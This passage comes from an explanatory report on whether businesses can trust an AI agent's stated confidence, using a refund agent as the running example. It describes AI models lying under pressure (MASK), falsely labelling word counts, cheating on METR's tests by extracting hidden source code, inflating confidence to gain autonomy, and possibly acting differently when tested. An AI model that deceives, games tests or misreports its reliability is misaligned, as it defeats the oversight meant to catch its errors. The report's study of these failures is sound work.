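| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The middle row shows the usual way to train a model to reason, which left the model's stated confidence useless. The ECE and the Brier score were both 0.37, the same as the share of wrong answers, which implies that stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every answer. Adding the Brier loss removed nearly all of the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other question sets, the ranking remained good, but the ECE was 0.21, about as bad as agent B's in the refund example. A model trained this way could therefore still need recalibration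 when its work changes.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP used a similar reward to train confidence in the outcome of a whole task, which the retailer needs. A Qwen2.5-7B agent carried out tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and at each step stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. About 20% of attempts succeeded both before and after training. The table gives the range of results across four versions of the reward, alongside the result expected from a forecast made without any information about the agent's work.

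| Measure | Before training | After training | Forecast without insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 | About 0 (constant forecast) |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.05 (constant forecast) |
| AUROC, all steps | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 to 0.85 (step number only) |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.50 (step number only) |
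| AUROC, first three steps, same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 | Not reported |

Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer. The trained agent's Brier score was about the same as that of a constant forecast, which gives the same confidence every time.

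Failed attempts last longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to one, regardless of the agent's confidence. A rule that rated early steps above late ones ranked steps better than the trained agent's confidence did. Within the first three steps, that rule is no better than chance, so position can't explain the improvement there.

The improvement from training came mainly from recognising hard tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no detectable improvement. At the first step, before the simulation had responded, the AUROC over all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but within a task it stayed at chance.

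This is still somewhat useful for deciding what a person checks. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A retailer with such an agent would have a better idea of which kinds of refund the agent tends to get wrong, though a list of past success rates for each kind might work about as well. The agent's confidence would be less likely to reveal that it had misread a particular order.

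In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling its good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward was responsible, because training also made the agent state its confidence more consistently. A version with 14 billion parameters improved from 0.70 to 0.73 in ALFWorld, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies used small models, so they don't show how much the same training would help a leading model.

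### Estimates from outside the agent

A separate statistical model can also estimate an agent's chance of success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents one that uses the record of an agent's attempt but doesn't read the text. It uses the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to each word or part of a word as it wrote. It reduces these to 48 numbers that describe, for example, how the probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step and how long the attempt was. A logistic regression then calculates a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of success. The weights are based on past attempts with known outcomes.

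The version that kept only the most useful of the 48 numbers ranked attempts better than the agent's stated confidence on all three question sets in the main comparison. Its AUROC was 0.75, against 0.66 for stated confidence, on short factual questions, 0.71 against 0.59 on advanced science questions, and 0.64 against 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE was 0.03 against 0.66, so nearly all of the benefit there came from better-calibrated confidence levels and very little from better ranking.

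The comparison gives the estimator an advantage, because it had learned from the outcomes of similar tasks and the stated confidence was uncorrected. Recalibrating the stated confidence could have closed much of the gap in ECE, but not the gap in AUROC. The outcomes are also slightly uncertain, because an AI judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases checked. Those labels aren't accurate enough to support an ECE as precise as 0.03.

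The scorer that Alves and Vermeersch built reads the model's internal state at the end of the answer. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.57 for the model's stated confidence and 0.72 when the same model graded its finished answer in a separate step. The stated confidence took only eight different values across 10,705 answers. Customers of most commercial models cannot access internal states, but scorers that used only the text of the passage, question and answer still had an AUROC of 0.80. All of these scorers needed training on tens of thousands of graded answers, which few retailers would have. A model with 2 billion parameters may also be unusually bad at judging its own answers.

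Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, come closer to the refund case, since three of their four task sets simulate customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They asked five models to assess the record of their own work, and compared this self-assessment with the models' word probabilities and with the agreement between repeated attempts. To measure agreement, they had each model repeat every task three times. In one version, another model judged whether the attempts had reached the same outcome.

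Agreement between repeated attempts was often the best predictor of success. In most settings, self-assessment was the best of the methods that take less compute, but no method was reliable for every model and task set, and the typical AUROC was uncertain by about 0.10 either way. Attempts can also agree when they are all wrong, as when an agent misreads the returns policy the same way every time. The retailer would have to run the repeats on a copy of its systems to avoid paying the same refund four times.

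### When a review is worth its cost

Once the retailer has a probability it can trust, from whatever source, it can compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a check. If the chance that a refund is right is *p* and a wrong refund costs *L* dollars, paying it without review costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. A review costs $3. The agent should therefore act alone when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < 3, which means *p* > 1 − 3/*L*.

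For a small refund, *L* is $60 and the threshold is 1 − 3/60 = 95%. For a large one, *L* is $300 and the threshold is 99%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the general rule, 1 − (review cost / error cost), and prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Miscalibration makes the rule expensive. A small refund with a true 95% chance of being right has an expected loss of 5% × $60 = $3, the same as the price of a review. If stated confidence is always 15 points too high, a 95% threshold lets through refunds with only an 80% chance of being right, and the expected loss on each is 20% × $60 = $12. The 400 refunds in the example would have cost $4,800 in wrong payments, while reviewing all of them would have cost $1,200.

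Underconfidence also wastes money, because employees then review refunds that were almost certainly right. But each unnecessary review costs only $3, while skipping a needed one can cost $60 or $300. A retailer that is unsure of its correction should therefore lean towards the lower confidence figure.

The rule also assumes that a review catches every error and never blocks a sound refund. Suppose employees catch only 80% of the wrong refunds. A review then prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the thresholds fall to 1 − 3/48 = 93.75% for small refunds and 1 − 3/240 = 98.75% for large ones. Fewer refunds are then worth reviewing, even though more money is lost overall. With a review, a small refund that has an 80% chance of being right would now cost $3 for the employee's time plus an average of $2.40 for missed errors, or $5.40 in total. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), a framework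 for deciding whether a company's agent is ready for deployment, includes human review in the system under test and measures reliability after the review.

Retailers may also have too few employees to review everything below the threshold. The best order of review then depends on the money at stake as well as the confidence. A large refund at 97% confidence has an expected loss of $9 and a small one at 90% has an expected loss of $6, so the large one should be reviewed first even though it is more likely to be right. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) assesses a review queue by how much wrong information remains in the items nobody reviews.

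Who applies the threshold also matters. Barkan and colleagues found that models playing a contractor chose sensibly given their own estimates, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that models use very different cut-offs for acting alone when nobody tells them how serious a mistake would be. When told how likely its prediction was to be correct, GPT-5-mini acted alone more often than not once that likelihood passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%.

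The researchers then told the models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as a referral, which makes 75% the best confidence threshold for acting. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices between acting and referring from 62% to only 64%. Letting it reason at length as well raised the share to 79%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87% under the same conditions. Further training on worked examples made Qwen3.5-9B almost perfect, but only when the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up figures and the share fell to about 84%. It would be safer for the retailer's own software, rather than the agent, to compare the corrected confidence with the threshold.

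The retailer can also skip the formula and choose the cut-off that would have cost least on a set of past cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, and calculates the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay. With this method, the score has to rank cases well but doesn't have to be calibrated. The cut-off still goes out of date for the same reasons as a recalibration record.

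### How much work can go ahead without review

A threshold is of little use if almost no cases pass it. To see how many would, an analyst can sort past cases from highest to lowest confidence and calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting these error rates against the share of cases automated gives a risk-coverage curve. In the refund example, agent A's curve is flat at 20%, while agent B's stays at zero for the first eight of the ten refunds and then climbs to 20%.

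The area under the curve sums this up in one number, and lower is better. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an area of 0.019 for Jev, a system that makes an agent's decisions alone when its confidence is high enough and escalates the rest. Escalating the same share at random gave 0.145. Jev's confidence was useful for routing even though it was not well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev made 69% of the decisions alone, and 250 of those 251 were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the share to 44% and could have prevented at most one error.

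Alves and Vermeersch started from a target accuracy for the automated answers and calculated what share of the work could go ahead without review. When no answers were held back for review, 81% were right on the familiar questions and 65% on the unfamiliar ones.

| Source of confidence | Share automated at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer using the model's internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
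| The same scorer on unfamiliar question sets | 39.1% | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Probabilities of the words in the answer | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Text-only scorer (the best of three at 95%) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| The same model grading its own answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stated confidence allowed no automation at any of the three targets, because even the answers with the highest ratings included too many wrong ones. Its uncorrected ECE was only 0.07, among the lowest of all the methods, so a buyer who looked only at calibration would have picked one of the worst measures for this purpose. The word probabilities and the text-only scorer both had an AUROC of 0.80, and they allowed a fair amount of automation at the 90% accuracy target but far less at 95%. AUROC doesn't reveal this drop because it covers the whole range of confidence, while a demanding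 target depends only on the top of that range.

The figures for unfamiliar questions are optimistic because Alves and Vermeersch already knew the answers when they chose those thresholds. Part of the drop comes from the questions being harder for the model, but the data don't show how much.

A retailer with a 95% review threshold will automate too many refunds if it treats 95% as a target for average accuracy, because the threshold applies to each refund. If 90 of 100 small refunds have a 99% chance of being right and the other ten have a 60% chance, the average is just over 95%. All 100 could then go through under a 95% target, at an expected cost of $294 in wrong payments, only $6 less than the cost of reviewing them all. If employees reviewed only the ten doubtful refunds, the expected total would be $84: $30 for the reviews and $54 for errors among the rest.

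How useful confidence is for this kind of routing seems to depend on the work. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study published online, tested the assumption that an agent reports low confidence on the decisions that need human review. It covers 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three sets of questions (school mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions) and on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Confidence was a meaningful signal on the questions but of little value on the repairs. Kaddour and colleagues also found that confidence was weak at ranking software patches, although Li and colleagues got good results on command-line tasks, many of which also involve programming.

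The study's author trusts the difference between the two kinds of work more than the exact figures, which may not hold for other models or benchmarks. A comparison of confidence with agreement between repeated answers covered only 110 cases, and the author calls it exploratory. Both models are also well behind current ones. The software repairs differ from the questions in subject, but they also take many steps while a question takes one reply, so the study can't show whether subject or length makes confidence uninformative. Refunds share features with both, since they take several steps but end in a fairly simple decision, and the retailer would have to draw the curve from its own cases.

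## When should a system's account of itself be doubted?

Recalibration works only while the agent keeps making the same kind of error, so it matters why a statement is wrong. Suppose the refund agent states 95% confidence in a refund that the retailer's policy doesn't allow. It may have misread the policy and had no sign of the mistake. It may have detected a problem and stated 95% anyway. Or its confidence figures may have been accurate while nobody acted on them, then risen once 95% was enough to skip a review. Outside records can make up for what the agent doesn't know, and training may make it more honest about what it does know. In the third case, where the agent's statements change with what it can gain from them, the retailer has to change the incentive or check the facts itself.

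### What a model knows that an observer doesn't

What an agent says about itself deserves special weight only if the agent has information about itself that an observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised what became the standard test for this in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, then asked both to predict how Llama would respond to new prompts. Typically, the models were given an unfinished sentence and had to predict the second character of Llama's continuation. If the examples were the only source of information, GPT-4o should have predicted at least as well as Llama, because it was the more capable model.

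Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o had a similar advantage in predicting itself. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reports the feature it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

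Whether an answer will be correct, however, depends on facts outside the model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which multiple-choice exam questions Llama would get right. The table shows their result alongside those of Binder and colleagues.

| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model predicting itself | Accuracy of another model |
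|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether a hint or a challenge would sway Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly | 77.6% | 78.2% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

The last two rows are closest to what the retailer needs, and neither shows an advantage. But the last row is weak evidence on its own. Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would have scored about as well.

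Xiao and colleagues have stronger evidence that past results predict a model's correctness better than its self-knowledge does. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the right and wrong answers of eight models. Its estimates of whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct had an AUROC 0.265 higher than the much larger Llama's own confidence. When the target was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training on all eight models' results gave an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.86 for training on the target's results alone. A retailer that has checked few of its own agent's refunds might therefore learn something from other agents' results.

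Models may still have some private knowledge that such comparisons hide. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. An observer can therefore predict a model's success well by judging whether a question is hard for models in general. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its internal state as it read the question, or from another model's internal state. Over all questions, using the model's own state gave little or no advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the advantage was about 5% for factual questions, but there was still none for mathematics. The main tests used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a model may not be able to report a signal that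 a classifier can read inside it.

More recent results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the two-model test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Some models could draw on a record of their reasoning, but the effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which have no such record. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in leading models too, though it varied between models and tasks. Even a clear advantage in self-prediction may not show privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict itself better simply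 because the two models differ in what they learn from training. Binder and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing pairs of models in both directions.

### Tests that alter a model's internal state

Another approach is to change something inside a model and see whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, when a prompt asked about a particular word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to name the concept, and it had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because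 otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

With 50 concepts and the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Many failures were odd. With the concept "ocean" injected, for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, it gave answers that suggested awareness of the concept in just 2 of 50 trials. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

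*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of the injections and named 14% of the concepts, while Llama 3.1 405B detected 32% and named 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama had 50. But when Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the real concept was. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying it, and then made up a concept. Injections also led Qwen to make other false claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often.

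Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it may not be detecting injections specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged and only told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these trials as injections too. When the models were given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama still scored near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular rather than monitoring their internal states as such.

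In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how hard such a task is by altering the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asking OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. The model was right 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99% of the time, and 37% of the time on an untrained version of the model with random weights. The alteration is therefore easy to detect in the activations, and a model could find it without any general ability to inspect its own workings. The model's accuracy also fell to 38% when they made the alteration at a different layer.

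Training can greatly improve these abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% on new concepts, with no false alarms. But unlike an injected concept, a misread returns policy leaves the agent's processing looking normal, so an agent that could detect every irregularity might still miss it. The experiments give the retailer no reason to prefer the agent's account of its own reliability to a record of checked refunds.

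### When a model says something other than what it knows

Some models carry a signal that they don't report. In *Latent Introspection*, a 2026 study of Qwen-32B and larger models, the models denied by default that there had been an injection, although the probabilities of their possible replies showed that they had registered it. Lederman and Mahowald found the same inside their models. When the final answer was no, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell again in the last layers. A model may have learned in training to deny such experiences, so its denial is not necessarily dishonest.

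To study dishonesty, researchers need evidence of what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then tests it three times on the same fact without pressure. If the three neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory statement under pressure counts as a lie. If they disagree, the model is treated as having no belief to lie about. A model that is sincerely wrong therefore counts as honest but inaccurate. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples and that even leading models readily lied under pressure. One kind of example tests whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already told. This could easily happen when an employee asks the refund agent about a payment it has just made.

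OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit its failures. The model first answers the user as usual, then receives an instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the real counts were different. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

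On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. OpenAI charts false alarms, in which the model confesses to a violation that didn't happen, but gives no average rate for them. The retailer would need the rates of both missed violations and false alarms for its own refunds, because false alarms would waste employees' time.

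OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is encouraging about honesty, but it also means confessions won't reveal mistakes the model doesn't know it made. An agent that has misread the returns policy would sincerely report that it had complied.

The scoring model usually can't determine whether a violation took place, so the method relies on the assumption that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that passes inspection. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the weak scorer's mistakes, while the confessions became more accurate. One contributor to a forum discussion, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that the assumption probably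 holds today but doubts it will for long. A false report that everything is fine contains no invented story to expose, and disproving it is as hard as checking the original work.

*Split Personality Training* (2026), a later approach, puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model produces its main answer. Training the add-on therefore can't alter that answer, whereas training a model to confess changes the same weights that produce its answers. This separation protects the quality of the work, but it doesn't by itself make it easier to detect a false report that everything is fine.

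### When permission depends on the statement

Suppose the agent knows how good it is, and its statement determines how much autonomy it gets. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what someone can learn from an informed party with slightly different interests. In the paper's model, nobody can check the informed party's claims, and false ones carry no penalty. Economists call such claims "cheap talk".

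To apply the model to refunds, suppose the agent's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the retailer chooses a degree of autonomy on the same scale. The retailer wants autonomy to match quality, and its loss is the square of the difference. The agent does best with a little more autonomy than its quality justifies, and its loss is the square of the distance from that level. If this bias is 0.1, an agent of quality 0.5 does best with autonomy of 0.6.

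The retailer can't rely on exact claims, because the agent would inflate them to offset a correction. If the retailer believed every number, an agent of quality 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the retailer subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the agent would claim 0.7. Recalibration works on an ordinary overconfident agent because its figures don't change in response to the correction.

A vague claim can remain credible, because exaggerating it would bring more autonomy than the agent wants. Suppose the agent says only whether its quality is below or above 0.3. The retailer's best response is to grant autonomy at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. An agent of quality 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. The dividing line falls at 0.3 because an agent of exactly that quality would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no reason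 to prefer either claim.

The same reasoning limits the number of possible claims. Let *b* be the bias, and let two neighbouring ranges have widths *w* and *w*′. An agent on the boundary would like autonomy *b* above it, and this point must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. The midpoints are *w*/2 below the boundary and *w*′/2 above it, so

*b* = (*w*′ − *w*)/4, which means *w*′ = *w* + 4*b*.

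Each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so two ranges, 0.3 and 0.7 wide, fit between 0 and 1. Three would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so at most two messages are possible. With a bias of 0.01, there is room for seven. With a bias above 0.25, only one range fits, so the agent's claims convey no information.

Two messages still help the retailer, reducing its average squared error from 0.083 with no information to 0.031 when it hears "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". But the calculation gives only an upper limit on what the retailer can learn. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, Sobel and Crawford's theorem also allows stable outcomes with any smaller number of messages, including a single message that carries no information.

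### Does an AI system have such a bias?

Training can produce the bias even if an AI system doesn't want autonomy. OpenAI notes that some training datasets reward a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty, and Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers left a model stating nearly 100% confidence whatever the question. These habits are fixed, so the retailer can use its records to correct for them. The kind of bias in the model would arise if training rewarded the result of the permission itself. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for completing refunds without help, and refunds with low stated confidence go to an employee. Training would then favour higher confidence figures, even for doubtful refunds. If the retailer raised its confidence threshold and the developer retrained the agent under the new rule, the figures could rise again.

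The developer may also have such a bias. It earns more if customers let its product do more work, and it chooses the training data and instructions that shape what the agent says. The retailer should therefore ask what the developer gains from the agent's statements, even if the agent has no preferences.

There is little direct evidence of how large this bias is. The models in the injection experiments had nothing to gain from either answer. Barkan and colleagues put simulated money at stake, but their models decided which contracts to accept, so exaggerated forecasts would not have won them extra permission. The retailer could run its own test by having the agent rate the same past refunds twice, once told that ratings of 95% or more lead to automatic payment and once told that the ratings are only for the retailer's records. If the ratings were higher with payment at stake, a record from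 before the agent was granted autonomy would be a poor guide to what followed. Equal ratings would be reassuring but not conclusive, since AI systems may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### Statements that still deserve weight

A sceptic should still take the agent seriously when it admits to a fault that could reduce its autonomy, just as a lender would more readily believe an applicant who discloses a debt than one who claims a high income. The cheap-talk model supports this, because an agent that wants more autonomy has no reason to understate its quality. The claim "below 0.3" is also more precise than "above 0.3", since it leaves a range of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

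Warnings can be worth acting on even when most of them are wrong. Suppose, using made-up rates, that 20 of 1,000 small refunds break the policy, and that the agent reports 18 of these but also raises a false alarm about 5% of the others. The retailer then gets 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. If it holds each payment until the agent has reported on it, reviewing all 67 warnings at $3 each costs $201 and prevents $1,080 in wrong payments, assuming that employees recognise the real violations.

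An admission is normally credible because it carries a penalty. OpenAI's training removes that penalty for confessions, so their credibility depends on how well the scoring works. A retailer could accidentally restore the penalty by withdrawing autonomy from agents that confess often. It would then keep the agents that confess least, and developers would have a reason to train their agents to confess less. It would be better to use a confession to decide whether to review the refund in question, and to base the grant of autonomy on errors that employees find in a random sample.

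The retailer can also accept statements that are easy to check, such as a report that a payment went through. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. The main risk is then withholding, which the retailer can address by requiring an order number, a delivery record and the relevant policy clause for every refund, and sending the request to an employee if any of them is missing. The retailer uses the agent's statement to find the relevant records and treats those records as the evidence.

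### The effect of confident wording on people

Employees who read the agent's explanations may also give them too much weight. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a model's standard explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be correct. Their judgements had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's own confidence, for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so the explanations didn't convey the information about accuracy that the model's confidence contained. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants' error was higher mainly because they overestimated the model's accuracy.

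This compounds the overconfidence in the models' own figures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that this overconfidence was worst on hard tasks. A detailed explanation is not necessarily reliable either. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected concept, it also described how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up. The letter that OpenAI describes contained false word counts that looked like proof of careful work.

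Persuasive wording also makes reviews less valuable. In the earlier example, employees caught 80% of the wrong refunds, and a reviewed small refund with an 80% chance of being right cost $5.40 on average. If confident explanations lower the catch rate to 50%, the average cost rises to $9. The retailer could guard against this by showing employees the order, the photo and the policy clause first, and the agent's recommendation only after they have formed their own view.

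## How much tested performance is enough?

The retailer can start building a track record while employees still approve every refund. If the employee notes whether the agent's proposal was right, each approval also tests the agent, with almost no extra work. The retailer has to decide what to record and how many refunds are enough.

### What to measure

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents can have the same average even if one always mishandles refunds to gift cards and the other fails at random. A retailer using the first agent can send gift-card refunds to an employee, but it can't plan around the second agent's failures.

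In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure what the average doesn't show. They devised twelve measures covering four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, using similar steps and resources. Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

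They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also faced reworded tasks, altered data formats and simulated faults in 20% of its tool calls.

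The score for consistent outcomes on a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. With five attempts, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures repeatability rather than skill. The table gives the range across the 15 agents, from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
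|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability (average of the three scores above) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure. They conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

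The improvement looks small partly because of the scale. Most agents were close to the maximum for robustness, so the average had little room to rise. The best agent also fell 0.13 short of a perfect overall score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. But the separate measures support the claim that reliability doesn't simply follow from skill. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In a rough calculation from the tracker's averages, only three of the 15 agents had a better Brier score than they would have had by always forecasting their own success rate.

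The τ-bench results are the most relevant to the retailer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. Most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the improvement was modest.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. An AI model judged the safety violations. Where they could, they used a setting that makes output as repeatable as possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also left out deliberate attacks, which a business that pays refunds should expect.

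They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. For example, if an agent independently has a 90% chance of getting each refund right, it has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting eight in a row right. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 98.7% chance of getting each one right.

### What counts as a success

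All of these figures depend on how success is defined. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that the definition mattered a great deal when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

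| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, and there were few to begin with. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

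The same choice could determine whether the refund agent passes its test. Suppose 300 large refunds all end with the right payment, but the agent skipped the identity check in 12 of them. If the retailer counts those 12 as failures, the error rate is 4%. If it counts them as successes, the agent has made no errors in 300 cases, just enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% (the test requires 299, as the next calculation shows). If it discards them, 288 error-free cases remain, 11 too few.

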